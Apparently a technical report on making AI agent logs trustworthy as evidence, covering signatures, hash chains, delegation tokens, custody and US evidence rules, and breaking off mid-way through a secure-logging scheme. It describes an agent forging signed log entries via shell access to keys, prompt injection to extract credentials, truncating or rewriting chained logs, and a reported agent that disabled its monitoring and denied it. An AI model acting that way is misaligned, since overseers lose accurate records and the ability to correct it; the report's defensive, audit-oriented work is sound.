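# Authenticity, integrity, completeness, custody and access in the logs of AI systems

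## What an AI system log is and what reviewers need from it

A log of an AI system is a stored, time-ordered series of entries about what the system received, did and returned. Logs matter more now that many AI systems work as agents, in which a model uses tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account over many steps, often with nobody watching. When somebody later disputes what an agent did, the reviewer (an auditor, investigator, regulator, court or sometimes the affected person) was usually not there and has to rely on the log.

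### One email, from request to delivery

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, gives sending an email as a typical agent action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through a constructed example in which a firm runs an agent that reads a folder of documents, summarises it and emails documents to people. In the example, the agent sends an attachment to an address outside the firm on 4 March 2026, on behalf of a user called Alvarez.

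Alvarez's request goes first to the harness, the ordinary software that runs the agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's description of its coding agent, explains that the harness runs the loop connecting user, model and tools. The harness joins the request to its standing instructions, the earlier conversation and a list of available tools, and sends all of this to the model. The model can only return text, so it cannot send an email itself. Here the text is a tool call, which names the tool, `send_email`, and gives the recipient and the attachment as arguments. The harness reads the call, performs any checks the operator has configured, and runs the tool. In Zhao's firm, a separate authorization server issues a permission, or "grant", once a person has approved the email, and a mail gateway sends the message. The harness passes the tool's result to the model, which writes a closing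 reply to the user. A long task repeats this loop many times, and the whole sequence is called the agent's trajectory.

Several programs touch the action on its way, and each could write an entry about it.

| Point in the action | Programs that could write an entry | What the entry could show |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Chat interface, harness | The request and the account it came from |
| Call to the model | Harness, model provider's servers | The exact text that the model received |
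| Model's reply | Harness, model provider's servers | Any reasoning text, and the tool call |
| Permission | Authorization server, harness | Who approved which recipient and which file |
| Tool execution | Harness, the tool itself | Which call ran, with what arguments and result |
| Outside effect | Mail gateway, recipient's mail server | That a message left, or arrived |

In the example, three of these programs wrote log entries. The authorization server logged Alvarez's approval of a grant at 10:02:11. The agent's own log has an entry at 10:02:14 with the user, the tool, the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment and the number of that grant. The gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15 with a fingerprint it computed itself, and the details match.

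Few deployed agents come with anything like this. The harness usually writes every entry because it is the one program through which every message passes. It must already keep the conversation history to send back to the model at the next step, so saving that history to a file takes little extra work. An entry from the gateway requires a second system, often another team, and someone to match the two records. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. They found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but the same software wrote it, and the other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. A language model read the code and had to quote the file and line for each verdict. A second vendor's model then judged all sixteen again, agreed on fifteen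 and gave one framework partial credit. Human annotators did not check this particular finding, so it rests on the two models' reading of the code. Even if one or two verdicts are wrong, the search shows that the software that runs an agent also writes its log by default.

### A log for debugging and a record for evidence

A reviewer has fewer advantages than an engineer who reads a log to find a bug. The engineer wrote the program or works near the person who did. If an entry is missing, she can add a line of code and run the program again, and she can delete the log once the bug is fixed. The reviewer is examining something the system has already done, such as sending an email, and a rerun may go differently. The party that supplies the log may also have good reason to hope that the reviewer finds nothing in it.

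The difference affects what people choose to log. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* marks the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) as a recommended field, but the chat history given to the model is "Opt-In", so an operator has to choose to collect it. In OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The sample entry for the tool's execution has the tool's name, its type and an identifier for the call, but not the city, which is in the messages. A similar log of the firm's email could show that `send_email` ran, when it ran and how many tokens the step used, but not who the recipient was. That is enough to trace a slow response, and leaving private correspondence out of a monitoring system is a sensible default, but such a log is close to useless in a dispute about who received a document.

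ISO's *Information and documentation* (2016), the first part of the records-management standard ISO 15489, defines records as information that an organisation or person creates, receives and maintains "as evidence and as an asset". ISO distinguishes records from other information by their role as evidence and their reliance on data about their context. A log, or part of one, becomes a record in this sense when somebody keeps and uses it as evidence of what happened. This changes the demands on the file, even if its contents stay the same. *Record Sufficiency*, a November 2026 paper on the records behind decisions, goes further than ISO's definition by also requiring a statement of what the record does not establish, which engineers would not normally add to a debugging log.

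### What a reviewer asks

*Auditable Agents* (2026) breaks the auditor's task into five questions: what the agent did, in what circumstances it acted, whether the action complied with a stated policy, who was responsible for it, and whether the evidence can be trusted.

The harness's entry shows that the harness ran a tool and received a result, but not whether the message left the organization. The mail gateway is in a better position to record that. There are also several correct answers to who sent the message: the user Alvarez, the agent (which the log identifies by name and version number), the model behind the agent, and a mail account that a human colleague might share. A reviewer who wants to assign responsibility needs all of them, and needs to know which ones the entry establishes and which it merely repeats.

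Reviewers also need to know the order of events. In the example, the approval is timestamped three seconds before the agent's log entry, but the two times come from different clocks. If the authorization server's clock ran more than three seconds slow, the approval came after that entry, and a policy that requires prior approval may not have been followed. Order is easier to establish within one log, provided that nobody has rearranged the entries.

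Reviewers also need to know whether an action was authorised. The agent at Zhao's firm sent a second email to a press address on 6 March. Its log shows that somebody using Alvarez's account clicked a confirmation in the chat interface. But the firm's policy required a grant from the authorization server that named the recipient and the attachment, and the server held none. Zhao cites a draft internet standard on agent identity, under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". A reviewer therefore needs both the text of the policy in force that day and an entry from the system that issues permissions.

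Some logs hold a reasoning trace, the text that a model generates while working out what to do. The trace is often the best clue to why an agent chose one recipient over another, but it is the agent's own account of itself, and a reviewer should weigh it as such. Zhao is blunter about the human side, and says that even a complete set of records cannot show what Alvarez understood or intended by approving an email.

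### Five properties and where they come from

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities. Its companion report on agents lists ten principles, including auditability, which requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both while it runs and "after execution". Under this principle, developers should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans that the agent rejected, and organisations that deploy agents should protect the logs against tampering.

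A log needs five properties to meet the demands in that sentence. It needs completeness because nobody can reconstruct an action from missing entries. It needs authenticity and integrity because verifying an entry requires knowing who wrote it and whether it has changed since. Access matters because authorised parties must be able to obtain the log and read it. Custody matters because "after execution" may mean a year later, when the file has passed through several hands.

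| Property | Definition | In the case of the email | Nearest older term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The entry comes from the writer it names and concerns the agent, model and person it names | The 10:02:14 entry comes from the firm's harness and concerns this agent, acting for Alvarez | The "identity" half of authenticity in archival theory |
| Integrity | The entries and their order have not changed since their writers made them | Nobody has altered the recipient or moved the approval ahead of the sending | "Unaltered", in ISO's integrity |
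| Completeness | Every event in scope has an entry, and every entry has the details needed to judge the event | Every email sent has an entry, with its recipient and attachment | "Complete", in ISO's integrity; completeness in financial auditing |
| Custody | The documented history of who held and could alter the log from its creation to its review | Who could edit or delete the file between 4 March and the audit | Unbroken custody in archives; chain of custody in forensics |
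| Access | What a given reviewer can obtain and read, in what form and on what terms | Whether the auditor gets the full entries, a redacted export or a summary | Usability |

The older list, from ISO 15489, consists of authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability. The Digital Preservation Coalition's *What is a record* explains these terms. An authentic record is what it purports to be, and comes from the sender and the time it purports to come from. A reliable record is a full and accurate representation of the facts. A record with integrity is complete and unaltered. A usable record is one that people can locate, retrieve and present in good time. Access includes usability but also requires the right to open the log, which a reviewer may lack even when the log is usable.

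When checking a log's integrity, a reviewer needs to ask separately whether entries were changed or deleted and whether every event was recorded in the first place. The UN Archives glossary repeats the ISO wording for integrity, "complete and unaltered", which suits a letter in a folder because a letter with a missing page is both incomplete and altered. In a log, an entry may be missing because somebody deleted it after the harness wrote it or because the harness never wrote it, and responsibility for these two failures lies in different places. As Zhao stresses, techniques that protect existing entries cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. A reviewer needs an independent account to find such an event. Financial auditors have long made the same distinction. In their international standard on assessing risk, which Zhao borrows from, "occurrence" means that the recorded events happened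 and "completeness" means that every event was recorded.

This report treats custody as a separate property, but archivists treat it as a ground for believing in authenticity. A definition in the glossary of the Society of American Archivists includes a document's "transmission, maintenance, and custody over time and space". The InterPARES Project's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002), from an international research programme on digital records, makes unbroken custody a condition for certifying copies. Forensic investigators treat custody separately, as the chain of custody. Each person who takes charge of an exhibit signs for it, with the date and time, so that a court can ask every holder what they did with it. The forensic approach suits AI logs better because the company whose agent is under suspicion usually holds the agent's log.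 By contrast, the archival scholar and InterPARES director Luciana Duranti (2007), in *The Reliability, Accuracy and Authenticity of Digital Records*, describes the proper custodian as a neutral third party with no stake in what the records contain.

The remaining part of authenticity is what the InterPARES Project calls identity. Its requirements separately list the person with the authority to issue a record, the person who composed it and the person whose electronic address it came from. For the firm's email, these would be Alvarez, a language model and the agent's mail account. The project drew up the requirements in 2002 for cases where all three were people or organisations, and an agent's log has to supply the identities that the drafters could take for granted.

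"Authenticity" is used more loosely outside archives. The US federal regulation on electronic records, as reproduced by FindLaw, describes it as protection against "unauthorized addition, deletion, alteration, use, and concealment", much of which would count as integrity under ISO's definition. So two vendors who both promise "authentic" logs may mean different things.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

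Three cryptographic tools recur wherever people try to secure a log.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data of any length. The same data always give the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Designers of hash functions aim to make it infeasible to find two files with the same hash. The gateway's entry could confirm the agent's entry about the attachment because both contained the same hash, so both programs had handled the same file, though neither log contained it. Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone who alters a file can also compute a new hash for it. A reviewer can therefore use a hash to detect the change only with a copy of the original hash from somewhere the culprit could not reach. In a hash chain, each log entry also contains the hash of the entry before it.

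A message authentication code is a tag computed from a log entry and a secret key. The writer attaches the tag to the entry, and a checker with the same key repeats the calculation and compares the results. A match shows that someone with the key produced the entry and that it has not changed since. Anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so if the harness and the company's log store share a key, the store can recognise the harness's entries, but an outside auditor cannot tell whether a given entry came from the harness or the store.

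A digital signature removes that ambiguity with a pair of keys. The writer signs an entry with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to sign. An auditor can therefore verify entries without being able to forge them. Duranti compares the digital signature to a medieval seal rather than to a handwritten signature. The comparison is a good one because a digital signature, like a seal, is evidence of a record's origin and intactness. Also like a seal, a private key can be used by whoever holds it. If the harness keeps the key on its own machine, a person who controls that machine can sign whatever they like.

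### Why accuracy is a separate matter

No single one of the five properties matches ISO's reliability, which requires an entry to be both full and accurate. Fullness is the same as completeness, but none of the five by itself guarantees accuracy, meaning that the entry is true.

Archivists have distinguished reliable records from authentic ones for decades. In *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995), Duranti defined a reliable record as one that people can treat as the fact it is evidence of, and an authentic record as one that is the document it claims to be. Proving that a record is authentic does not make it any more reliable than it was when it was created. By her account, people in the early Middle Ages trusted a document because of the notary or royal judge who issued it, and the seal showed later readers only that they had the same document. She wrote that a seal or time stamp likewise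 does not make a carelessly produced electronic message reliable. The InterPARES Project's *What is an authentic record in the traditional environment* describes a reliable record as one whose content you can trust, while "an authentic record is one whose provenance you can believe". By 2007 Duranti was listing accuracy, the correctness and precision of the content, as a third quality.

An AI agent's log can contain false statements from the model or from the harness that records its output. If the model tells Alvarez that it attached the signed contract when it attached a draft, the harness logs the reply word for word. The entry accurately records what the model wrote, but a reviewer who quotes the reply as a finding has mistaken the model's claim for a fact. The harness can also write something untrue itself, through a bug or by design. Dai and colleagues tested this with aider, a coding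 agent, after adding a hash chain to its log. In fourteen runs they made the harness insert a sentence the model never produced, and in fourteen more they made it leave out the model's reply. The chain verified on all twenty-eight, as it should have, because nobody had changed the logs after the harness wrote them. AI models then read the logs. When asked only what had happened, one of them quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all fourteen cases. When asked directly whether the log was faithful, it flagged all fourteen, but it also flagged five of thirteen accurate logs.

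Reviewers therefore have to judge an entry's accuracy from the circumstances in which it was made, or by comparing it with something else. Duranti says users should look for a controlled routine, a short interval between the event and the entry, and a competent maker with a duty or a direct interest in getting it right. A harness does well on the first two, since it writes entries automatically and within moments. The duty and the interest belong to whoever built and configured the harness, and for most agents that is the party whose conduct the reviewer is examining.

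## Authenticity: who wrote the entry and which agent acted

The agent's log entry for the email of 4 March lists an agent, `doc-agent/2.4.1`, and a user, `user:alvarez`. A reviewer who wants to rely on it has to establish both that the firm's harness wrote the entry and that the entry identifies the right agent and person. These need separate checks, because somebody could type an accurate entry into the file by hand, and a genuine entry can attribute the email to the wrong agent if two agents log in with the same account. A digital signature helps to establish who wrote the entry but does little to establish who sent the email. Establishing the sender depends on how the firm gives its agents identities.

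### Signing an entry and checking it

Before logging begins, the firm generates a public key and a private key for the harness, which keeps the private one. An issuer, such as the firm's own certificate authority, then signs a certificate, a statement that the public key belongs to this named program between two dates. Without a certificate, a reviewer could establish only that a holder of the matching private key had signed the entry.

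The name in a certificate is only as reliable as the issuer's checks. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft internet standard by engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's AWS, Okta and other companies. It lists evidence that an issuer might examine, from hardware-backed measurements of the software to the operator's assertions, but does not require any particular kind. Two certificates can therefore look much the same even if one issuer measured the software and the other relied on the operator's assertions.

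When the harness writes the 10:02:14 entry, it puts the fields into a fixed order and format, because a stray space would change the hash. It hashes the result, signs the hash with its private key and stores the signature beside the entry. The signature doesn't protect any field left out of the signed text. Kasselman and colleagues give the example of a scheme for signing web requests, where one signed component typically covers the path of the web address but not the name of the server. In a log, if the signature covered the tool and its arguments but not the agent's name, somebody could relabel the entry as another agent's work and the signature would still verify.

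A reviewer with the entry, the signature and the certificate then makes four checks:

1. Put the entry into the same format and compute its hash.
2. Use the public key in the certificate to check that the signature matches this hash.
3. Check the issuer's signature on the certificate, and the signature on the issuer's own certificate if there is one, up to an issuer that the reviewer has reason to trust.
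4. Check that the certificate was in force, and that nobody had revoked it, when the harness signed.

The last check is difficult because it depends on the time of signing, and the time in the entry comes from the harness. Agents' certificates also tend to be short-lived, which Kasselman and colleagues recommend so that a stolen credential soon stops working. The certificate will therefore have expired long before an audit. The expiry doesn't matter if somebody has kept the certificate and the issuer's public key from the day of the email, but firms routinely replace these keys and have little day-to-day reason to keep the old ones.

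In the same draft, an agent can also sign its requests to other services by attaching a proof token, a short signed message with the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number. A mail gateway that kept this token would hold evidence made with the agent's key, outside the agent's own log. But Kasselman and colleagues also repeat the standard security advice that services should log an identifier or a hash instead of the full token. This advice is sensible because a thief who reads the log may be able to reuse some kinds of token. But a reviewer who has only the hash cannot check the signature unless somebody else kept the token.

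### Who can use the signing key

A signature shows that someone or something used the private key, and on an agent's machine several people or programs may be able to do so. Many agents can run any command in a shell. If the harness keeps its key in a file and runs the agent's commands under its own user account, those commands can read the key or call the signing program. The agent could then forge an entry with a valid signature.

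Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model access to the agent's credentials, partly because an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or document that trick the model into disclosing them (prompt injection). Keeping the signing key out of the text the model reads isn't enough if a shell command can still read the key file. Storing the key in a secure chip makes it much harder to copy, but programs on the machine can usually still use the chip to sign, so a compromised harness could sign false entries for as long as it had access to the chip.

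The key is safer on a machine that the agent cannot reach, but this gives limited protection if the harness still writes the entries. A separate service that signs whatever the harness sends can show that the harness submitted an entry, and perhaps when, but not that the entry is true. The invented sentences that Dai and colleagues had the harness insert into aider's log passed the hash chain check, and they would have passed this one too.

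A leaked key also casts doubt on genuine entries from before the leak, because a thief can backdate forged entries. To trust the older entries, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the log that they existed before the key leaked.

### Which agent was it?

Agents often share credentials. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton 2026), an exploratory draft by an Anthropic employee that does not represent the company's position, explains why. Agent platforms now host many agents for each customer, perhaps one for every chat channel or code repository. The person who creates an agent usually has no authority to issue credentials for the services it will use, so all the agents in an installation end up sharing one. Suppose the firm's document agent and a second agent both log in to the mail gateway as `mail-bot`. The gateway's entry is then genuine, but it doesn't show which of the two agents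 sent the email.

The confusion is worse when an agent uses a person's login. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) imagine a physician's diagnostic agent that logs in to a patient portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as a physician and gives it all the patient's records, including a video that the text-only agent cannot process. South and colleagues worry about the resulting diagnosis, but the portal's log would also be misleading, because it would show a physician opening files that no physician had looked at.

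*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and compares the credentials that agents commonly use. None of these credentials alone can connect an action with an agent, a person and a task.

| Credential | What a service can establish from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key (a fixed password for a program) | The caller had the key | Which agent, person or intruder the caller was |
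| Identity token from a sign-in | A particular person signed in | Whether that person authorised the action |
| Delegated access token | The caller has permission for a type of action, such as sending email | Which task and recipient the person had in mind |
| Proof-of-possession token | The caller controls a particular private key | Whether the model chose the action for an authorised purpose |
| Workload identity | Which running program made the call | Which user and task the program was serving |

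Carleton's draft would give each agent an identifier that the platform never changes or reassigns. A display name such as "Support Triage Agent" would be only for people to read, because anyone may rename an agent. The identifier is unique only within the issuer that signs for it, so a log has to record both the identifier and the issuer. The platform vouches for its agents, so a service that trusts the platform cannot independently detect when the platform attributes a request to the wrong one. The scheme also doesn't address what Surapani and colleagues call shadow agents, the unregistered scripts and assistants that employees run on borrowed keys.

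### Which version of the agent?

An identifier that picks out one agent may not show how that agent worked on a given date. Model providers often offer a general model name and later point it at a newer version, so the same name can refer to different models in March and June. OpenTelemetry's conventions have separate fields for the model the operator requested and the model that responded, which helps if the provider returns a precise version. An operator that runs a model on its own machines can also log a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but a customer of a hosted model has to rely on the provider's label.

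The model is also just one part of the agent. The agent's behaviour depends on its standing instructions, its tools and the harness's settings, and some of these can change without anyone releasing a new version. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email. A company that provides a tool may also change the tool's description on its own server. In either case, the agent's identifier could remain `doc-agent/2.4.1`.

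Zhao therefore accepts that a deployed agent is the one its operator documented only if the log of the run identifies the model, the tool definitions and each control, such as the approval step, and all of these match the versions in force. Current guidance does not go that far. According to Zhao, a draft on documentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. A simple way to meet Zhao's standard is to put a hash of the complete configuration in every entry and archive each configuration separately. Without the archive, a reviewer could tell whether two runs had the same configuration, but not what it was.

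### Tokens that name the person and the agent

South and colleagues propose linking an agent to the person it works for by extending OpenID Connect, a widely used standard for signing in to one website through an account with another. Alvarez first signs in to an identity provider, which issues a token that identifies him. He then registers the agent with the provider, and the agent gets its own token with an identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limits. Finally, Alvarez signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two, for instance by their hashes, and sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether he has withdrawn it.

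When the agent asks a mail service to send an email, it presents these tokens. The service checks Alvarez's signature, confirms that the two identity tokens are valid, and compares the request with the permission. If another agent presented the delegation token with its own identity token, the hash would not match. A service that keeps the tokens can later show that Alvarez's key authorised this particular agent to send email until a given date. It may not be able to show that Alvarez himself used the key, because most people have no signing key of their own. If a software vendor holds the key for him, the vendor can also sign delegations in his name.

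The draft by Kasselman and colleagues avoids this problem by having an authorization server sign the token. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. In the July 2026 text, the user signs in to the server, preferably with a phishing-resistant method, and approves the access there, since a click in the agent's chat window is not enough. The server then issues an access token with the agent's identifier in the `client_id` field and the user's in the `sub` field. Nobody needs a personal signing key, but the evidence is the server's statement that Alvarez approved, rather than Alvarez's own signature as in South and colleagues' token.

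A token may still permit far more than the person meant. Surapani and colleagues note that a typical permission such as `email.send` doesn't specify the recipient, the task or any limits on content. South and colleagues propose that a language model translate the user's plain-English instructions into precise rules about files and services, which the user then reviews. They consider such instructions too ambiguous to enforce alone. The grants at Zhao's firm are narrow enough for a reviewer to compare them directly with the email.

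### Delegation along a chain of agents

Identities are harder to preserve when agents pass work to each other. Suppose Alvarez asks a planning agent to prepare a file for outside counsel, and the planning agent asks a second agent to email it. Surapani and colleagues describe a common failure. The planning agent passes on only part of the request, and the second agent calls the mail tool with a credential that identifies the running program but not the user. The mail service authenticates its caller correctly, but its log doesn't mention Alvarez.

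One remedy is for the second agent to exchange the token it received for a new one from the authorization server, with narrower permissions and Alvarez still in the user field. Under the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), the server can also list the chain of agents in the new token, with the current agent on the outside and earlier ones nested inside it. Services must disregard the earlier agents when they decide whether to allow a request, so the nested names serve only as history. The server does not have to include them, and the standard also permits impersonation, in which a service cannot distinguish the agent from the user. Impersonation is convenient for older software, but it is the worst option for a reviewer, who may be unable to tell whether Alvarez or one of the two agents sent the email.

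Some tools skip the exchange and forward the token they received. Kasselman and colleagues advise against this because it makes theft easier. It also damages attribution, since the next service receives the original agent's token on a request that the tool made. For calls between a company's internal services, their draft suggests transaction tokens, each tied to a single transaction and given a unique number. If the services log this number, their entries can be joined into one chain.

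The chain is most likely to break between organisations. A mail service may trust the platform that hosts the agent without knowing anything about the person who made the request. Surapani and colleagues list several unsettled questions, including who may vouch for another company's agent and how quickly partners learn that a permission has been withdrawn. A reviewer may need logs from each company's authorization server and a shared transaction number to connect them.

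### An agent's account of itself

An agent's description of its own conduct is testimony, and it can be false even when the log entry is correctly signed and attributed. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a monitoring integration from a program and then told the user that it had not (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

### Machine records in US courts

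US federal courts ask a fairly modest question about authenticity. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party that offers an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims. The other side can still dispute it, and the jury, if there is one, decides whom to believe. Three provisions matter most for logs:

- Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to authenticate the output of a process or system with evidence that describes it and shows that it "produces an accurate result". An engineer from the firm might testify about how the harness writes its entries.
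- Rule 902(13), in force since December 2017, lets a qualified person give that evidence in a written certification, so that the engineer need not appear unless the other side raises a real dispute.
- Rule 902(14), from the same date, does the same for copies of electronic data. The person certifying will usually have compared the hash of the copy with the hash of the original.

A certification under Rule 902(14) shows that the court has a true copy of the firm's log, but not that the original log was accurate. A certification under Rule 902(13) also covers the system that produced the log, but the qualified person who signs it may well work for the company whose agent is in question.

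To authenticate an AI agent's log, the firm should show that its harness accurately records the model's inputs and outputs, not that the model's statements are true. The wording of Rule 901(b)(9) makes it easy to confuse the two. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, discusses the criticism that the rule conflates authentication with reliability. However, an October 2025 memo to the committee that drafts the evidence rules warned that abolishing the rule could have unintended consequences for simpler machine records.

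The committee has also considered a rule for AI output, proposed Rule 707. As Law360 quotes it, the rule would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert and the same evidence would count as expert testimony if it came from a human witness. The court could then admit the evidence only if it met the reliability requirements for expert testimony. An entry showing that a tool ran at 10:02:14 would probably fall outside the rule, since it offers no opinion. The rule would be much more likely to cover a language model's conclusion, after reading the log, that a particular agent caused a leak.

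Rule 707 is not in force. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer, reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and that the comment period ended in February 2026. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance it. After that decision, any version was more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The subject is still on the agenda, and a small conference is planned for autumn 2026, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The American Bar Association opposes the proposal as redundant, arguing that the existing rules for experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis.

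Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks the existing rules are mostly adequate but sees a gap when non-experts testify about AI output. His abstract, posted on Legal Theory Blog in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), says that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. A dispute over an agent could easily produce a similar case. An employee might testify that the agent told her it had never sent the document, even though she has no idea whether that is true.

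### How long a signature stays good

A court in 2036 may need to rely on a signature made in 2026. It can still do so if the certificate has expired, but it might not be able to if the signing algorithm has been broken. Anyone who can work out private keys from public ones could then forge an entry and backdate it to 2026, and a reviewer could not tell it from a genuine old entry by its signature.

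With RSA, a widely used signature algorithm, the public key contains a very large number, and anyone who can factor that number can compute the private key. Shorter keys contain smaller numbers, which are easier to factor. NIST's guidance has ruled out 1024-bit keys for new signatures since 2014, so short keys mainly endanger old archives and neglected systems.

A large enough quantum computer could also factor much longer RSA keys and would break most other signature algorithms in common use. An operator cannot know whether somebody will build one while the log still matters.

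Operators can protect old signatures without knowing which algorithm will fail. A timestamping service takes a hash of the entry and its signature, adds the current time and signs the result with its own key. If the harness's algorithm fails in 2030, a sound timestamp from 2026 still shows that the signature existed when nobody could have forged it. The timestamp is itself a signature and will also weaken, so the holder of the log has to obtain a new timestamp, made with a stronger algorithm, that covers the old one. This has to happen before the old algorithm fails, because a later timestamp could also cover forgeries. The IETF's *Evidence Record Syntax* (2007) sets out this procedure and requires the holder to hash the original data again if the hash function is weakening. One timestamp can cover millions of entries, so the holder needs few of them.

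In 2024 NIST published two post-quantum signature standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. An operator can use either for new entries, but the signatures are large. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, a common current algorithm, so the operator of a busy agent might sign entries in batches. For existing logs, a timestamp with a post-quantum signature over the whole archive would protect every entry against later forgery, but it would also preserve any changes somebody had already made.

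## Integrity: detecting changes, deletions and rewritten histories

A signature on the 10:02:14 entry lets a reviewer check that nobody has altered that entry, but somebody could still delete the entry and its signature together. A reviewer can detect a deletion only if the writer links the entries to each other and someone other than the log's holder records how far the log had got. Most designs combine a few standard parts (hash chains, secret keys, trees of hashes and outside checkpoints), and each part deals with an attack that the others miss.

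### A hash chain worked by hand

A toy hash chain with four entries is small enough to work through on paper. A two-digit number stands for each entry's text. Each entry's hash is the last two digits of the sum of its own number and 7 times the previous entry's hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so its calculation uses 0 as the previous hash.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
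| 1. Alvarez asks the agent to send a document | 14 | 7 × 0 + 14 = 14 | 14 |
| 2. `send_email` runs, with an outside recipient | 52 | 7 × 14 + 52 = 150 | 50 |
| 3. The gateway accepts the message | 31 | 7 × 50 + 31 = 381 | 81 |
| 4. The agent replies to Alvarez | 27 | 7 × 81 + 27 = 594 | 94 |

Now somebody edits entry 2 so that the email appears to have gone to a colleague inside the firm. The new text has the number 38. A reviewer who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 14 + 38 = 136, so the hash should be 36. The stored hash is 50, so the check fails. If the culprit replaces the 50 with 36, entry 2 passes but entry 3 fails, because 7 × 36 + 31 = 283 gives 83 and the stored hash is 81. The culprit therefore has to replace every later hash, with 83 for entry 3 and 08 for entry 4. The chain is then 14, 36, 83, 08, and every check passes.

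Recomputing a chain made with a real hash function such as SHA-256 is just as mechanical, and a laptop can recompute a hundred thousand entries in seconds. The rewritten chain ends in 08 instead of 94, but a reviewer can detect this only by comparing it with a copy of the 94 kept somewhere the culprit couldn't reach.

dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, therefore distinguishes a local attacker, who can edit files but cannot forge outside signatures, from one who can rewrite the full log. His own harness, NeuroSploit, runs agents that try to break into computer systems with the owner's permission. It chains its log, and its tests catch altered and removed entries. Lodging hashes outside, which would catch a full rewrite, was still only a design in September 2026. Two other systems from 2026 leave that step to the operator. *aiAuthZ*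 (2026), a permission system for agents, supplies the latest hash for operators to lodge elsewhere. BioFirewall, which screens AI-made plans for genome editing, has a similar provision but no outside store of its own. A vendor's statement that a log is "hash-chained" thus gives a reviewer little protection against the operator until she knows who else holds the hashes.

### A shortened chain is still valid

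If the culprit deletes entries 3 and 4 from the original log, the remaining hashes, 14 and 50, both pass. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) points out that every opening stretch of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so a reviewer cannot tell a shortened log from one that was always short. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because a log with entries 1 and 2 has no gap.

The end of a log is also where a culprit is most likely to delete entries. An intruder wants to remove the traces of the break-in, and an operator whose agent did damage may want the log to end just before the damage. A closing entry gives some protection because its absence suggests that something is missing, but a harness that crashes also leaves no closing entry.

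The usual remedy is a checkpoint that contains the latest hash and the number of entries. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on agents that run in long loops, describes a checkpoint that authenticates both. If the checkpoint covers four entries and the operator produces only two, the length check fails. A fifth entry is unprotected until the next checkpoint.

An operator may also have a lawful reason to delete content, such as a customer's request to erase personal data. Removing whole entries would break the chain, so *aiAuthZ* hashes a digest of the content instead of the content itself. The operator can then erase the content and leave the rest of the entry, including its hash, in place. The erasure gets its own entry. A reviewer can still verify that a decision happened and what its outcome was, but can no longer read the erased content.

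### Keys that change after every entry

A secret key prevents outsiders from recomputing the chain. *Safety Does Not Compose* replaces the plain hash with HMAC, a standard way of building a message authentication code from a hash function:

`h_j = HMAC_k(j || e_j || h_(j-1))`

Here `e_j` is entry number j, `k` is the secret key, `h_(j-1)` is the previous entry's tag, and `||` means joining data end to end. This scheme detects changes made by someone without the key. For an altered log to pass the check, the first entry that differs from the original would need a valid tag for text that the key's holder never tagged, and HMAC is designed to make forging such a tag infeasible.

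The harness needs the key to write entries, so an intruder who takes over its machine gets the key and can recompute everything back to the first entry. In 1997 the cryptographers Bellare and Yee proposed changing the key as the log grows, so that an intruder who steals the current key still cannot alter entries made before the break-in. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit them with first defining this property for audit logs.

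Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, combined changing keys with a hash chain. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere first share a starting key, `A_0`. In the full scheme, which the pair had already set out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the machine also encrypts each entry. Without the encryption, it adds entry `D_j` in three steps:

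1. Extend the hash chain: `Y_j = hash(Y_(j-1), D_j)`.
2. Tag the result with the current key: `Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j)`.
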